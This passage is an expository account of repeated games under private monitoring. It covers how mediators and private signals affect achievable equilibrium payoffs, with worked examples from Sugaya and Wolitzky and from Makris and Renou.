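| Player 2 plays L | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, −3 |
| Player 2 plays M | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 6, −3 | 0, 3 |
| Player 2 plays R | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −6, −3 | 0, 3 |

Only (U, L) gives the players a total above 3. But player 1 would gain 1 by playing D instead of U, so she needs a reward worth at least 6 in the next period. The largest available reward is 6, from (T, M). Even if all later play is as good for her as possible, (T, M) must follow (U, L) with probability at least 3/5.

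Suppose both players see all past actions, and a mediator may also give them private recommendations. When the mediator tells player 2 to play M after (U, L), he believes that player 1 will play T with probability at least 3/5. Switching from M to L then gains him at least 1.2, while no future reward is worth more than 0.6 to him. He therefore switches, so player 1 loses her reward and the average total cannot exceed 3.

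In the version without a mediator, player 2 sees only a private signal. In the first period, player 2 plays L, while player 1 plays U with probability 1/3 and D with probability 2/3. After U, player 2 sees the signal $m$. After D, he sees $m$ or $r$ with equal probability. In the second period, player 1 plays T if she began with U and B if she began with D. Player 2 plays M after $m$ and R after $r$.

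After $m$, player 2 thinks T and B equally likely, so M and L are both worth 0 to him, and he is willing to play M. Player 1 gets 2 + 6/6 = 3 by starting with U and 3 + 0 by starting with D, so she is willing to mix. If she started with D, she cannot profit from playing T in the second period, because player 2 is equally likely to play M or R. From the third period on, they can play (D, L), which is an equilibrium of the one-period game. The average total is then about 3.28, which is more than the players can achieve with both perfect monitoring and a mediator.

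Player 2 cooperates because he cannot tell from his signal whether he is in a case where he would want to cheat. Extra signals removed Bayes correlated equilibria for the same reason, but here the information is about another player's past action.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also show when this cannot happen. With two players, a sufficient condition is that, for some feasible pair of payoffs, neither player would disobey any recommendation if obeying gave him his payoff from that pair in future and disobeying gave him the lowest payoff the other could hold him to. This requires moderate patience; in the example, the discount factor must exceed 19/25. Above the threshold, players with perfect monitoring and a mediator can get arbitrarily close to payoffs at least as good for both as those in any equilibrium under private monitoring. Because the mediator occasionally recommends every combination of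 actions, a player told to punish a deviator cannot tell whether anyone has deviated.

This bound can be much tighter than the one feasibility alone gives. In one of their examples, two firms set prices repeatedly with a discount factor of 1/2, and each can guarantee itself 25 per period. Firm 1 does best in a single period when it charges a low price and firm 2 charges a high one, which gives them 90 and 15. Firm 2 could get 40 by matching the low price. It will forgo this gain of 25 only if its future payoffs average at least 50, which leaves firm 1 at most 75. Firm 1 can therefore average no more than ½·90 + ½·75 = 82.5, whatever the firms observe about each other. Among all feasible payoffs that give firm 2 at least 25, firm 1's best is 87.5, so the firms' impatience lowers firm 1's best average payoff by at least 5.

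*Unattainable Payoffs for Repeated Games of Private Monitoring* (Cherry, 2010), a working paper to which Lones Smith contributed, studies which payoffs players cannot achieve in such games. *Bounding payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) gives a bound on payoffs for any number of players. The bound applies to every repeated game with a fixed discount factor, but in some games it is higher than any payoff the players can achieve.

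### A mediator who speaks at every stage

An analyst who does not know what players observe about one another's actions needs a version of Bayes correlated equilibrium for games with several stages. In Makris and Renou's definition, a mediator knows all past and present states, signals, actions and recommendations, and privately recommends an action to each player at each stage. Players who have obeyed so far must want to obey again, assuming the others have obeyed and will keep obeying.

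An expansion now gives players further signals at every stage, and these may depend on past actions. Makris and Renou prove that the multi-stage Bayes correlated equilibria produce exactly the outcomes of Bayes Nash equilibria across all such expansions, as in the equivalence theorem for one-stage games. They define an expansion by a rule for which signals follow each possible history, because a joint distribution of states and signals might not determine what players see after a deviation.

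In their introductory example, player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 then chooses L or R without seeing player 1's choice. Player 2 gets 1 from R in either case, but L gives him 2 after T and 0 after B. Player 1 gets 2 from (T, L), 3 from (B, L) and 1 from (B, R), and she always prefers B if her choice does not affect player 2's. Even if a mediator gave each player a complete plan at the start, player 1 would still choose B, so the only outcome would be (B, R), with payoffs of 1 each.

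A mediator who speaks at each stage can give player 1 a higher payoff. He recommends T or B to her with equal probability, then recommends L to player 2 if she obeyed and R if she did not. On hearing "L", player 2 thinks T and B equally likely, so L gives him an expected payoff of 1, the same as R. Player 1 obeys "T" because playing B instead would give her 1 rather than 2, and she obeys "B" because it gives her 3, her highest payoff. On average, player 1 gets 5/2 and player 2 gets 1. No expansion can give player 1 more, because player 2 can always secure 1 by playing R.

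Signals can replace this mediator too. Player 1 privately sees $t$ or $b$ with equal probability, and player 2's signal tells him only whether her action matched her signal. If player 2 could see the action itself, he would respond to B with R, and player 1 could get at most 2. Giving player 2 more initial information about past actions therefore removes outcomes here, as more initial information about the state does in a one-stage game.
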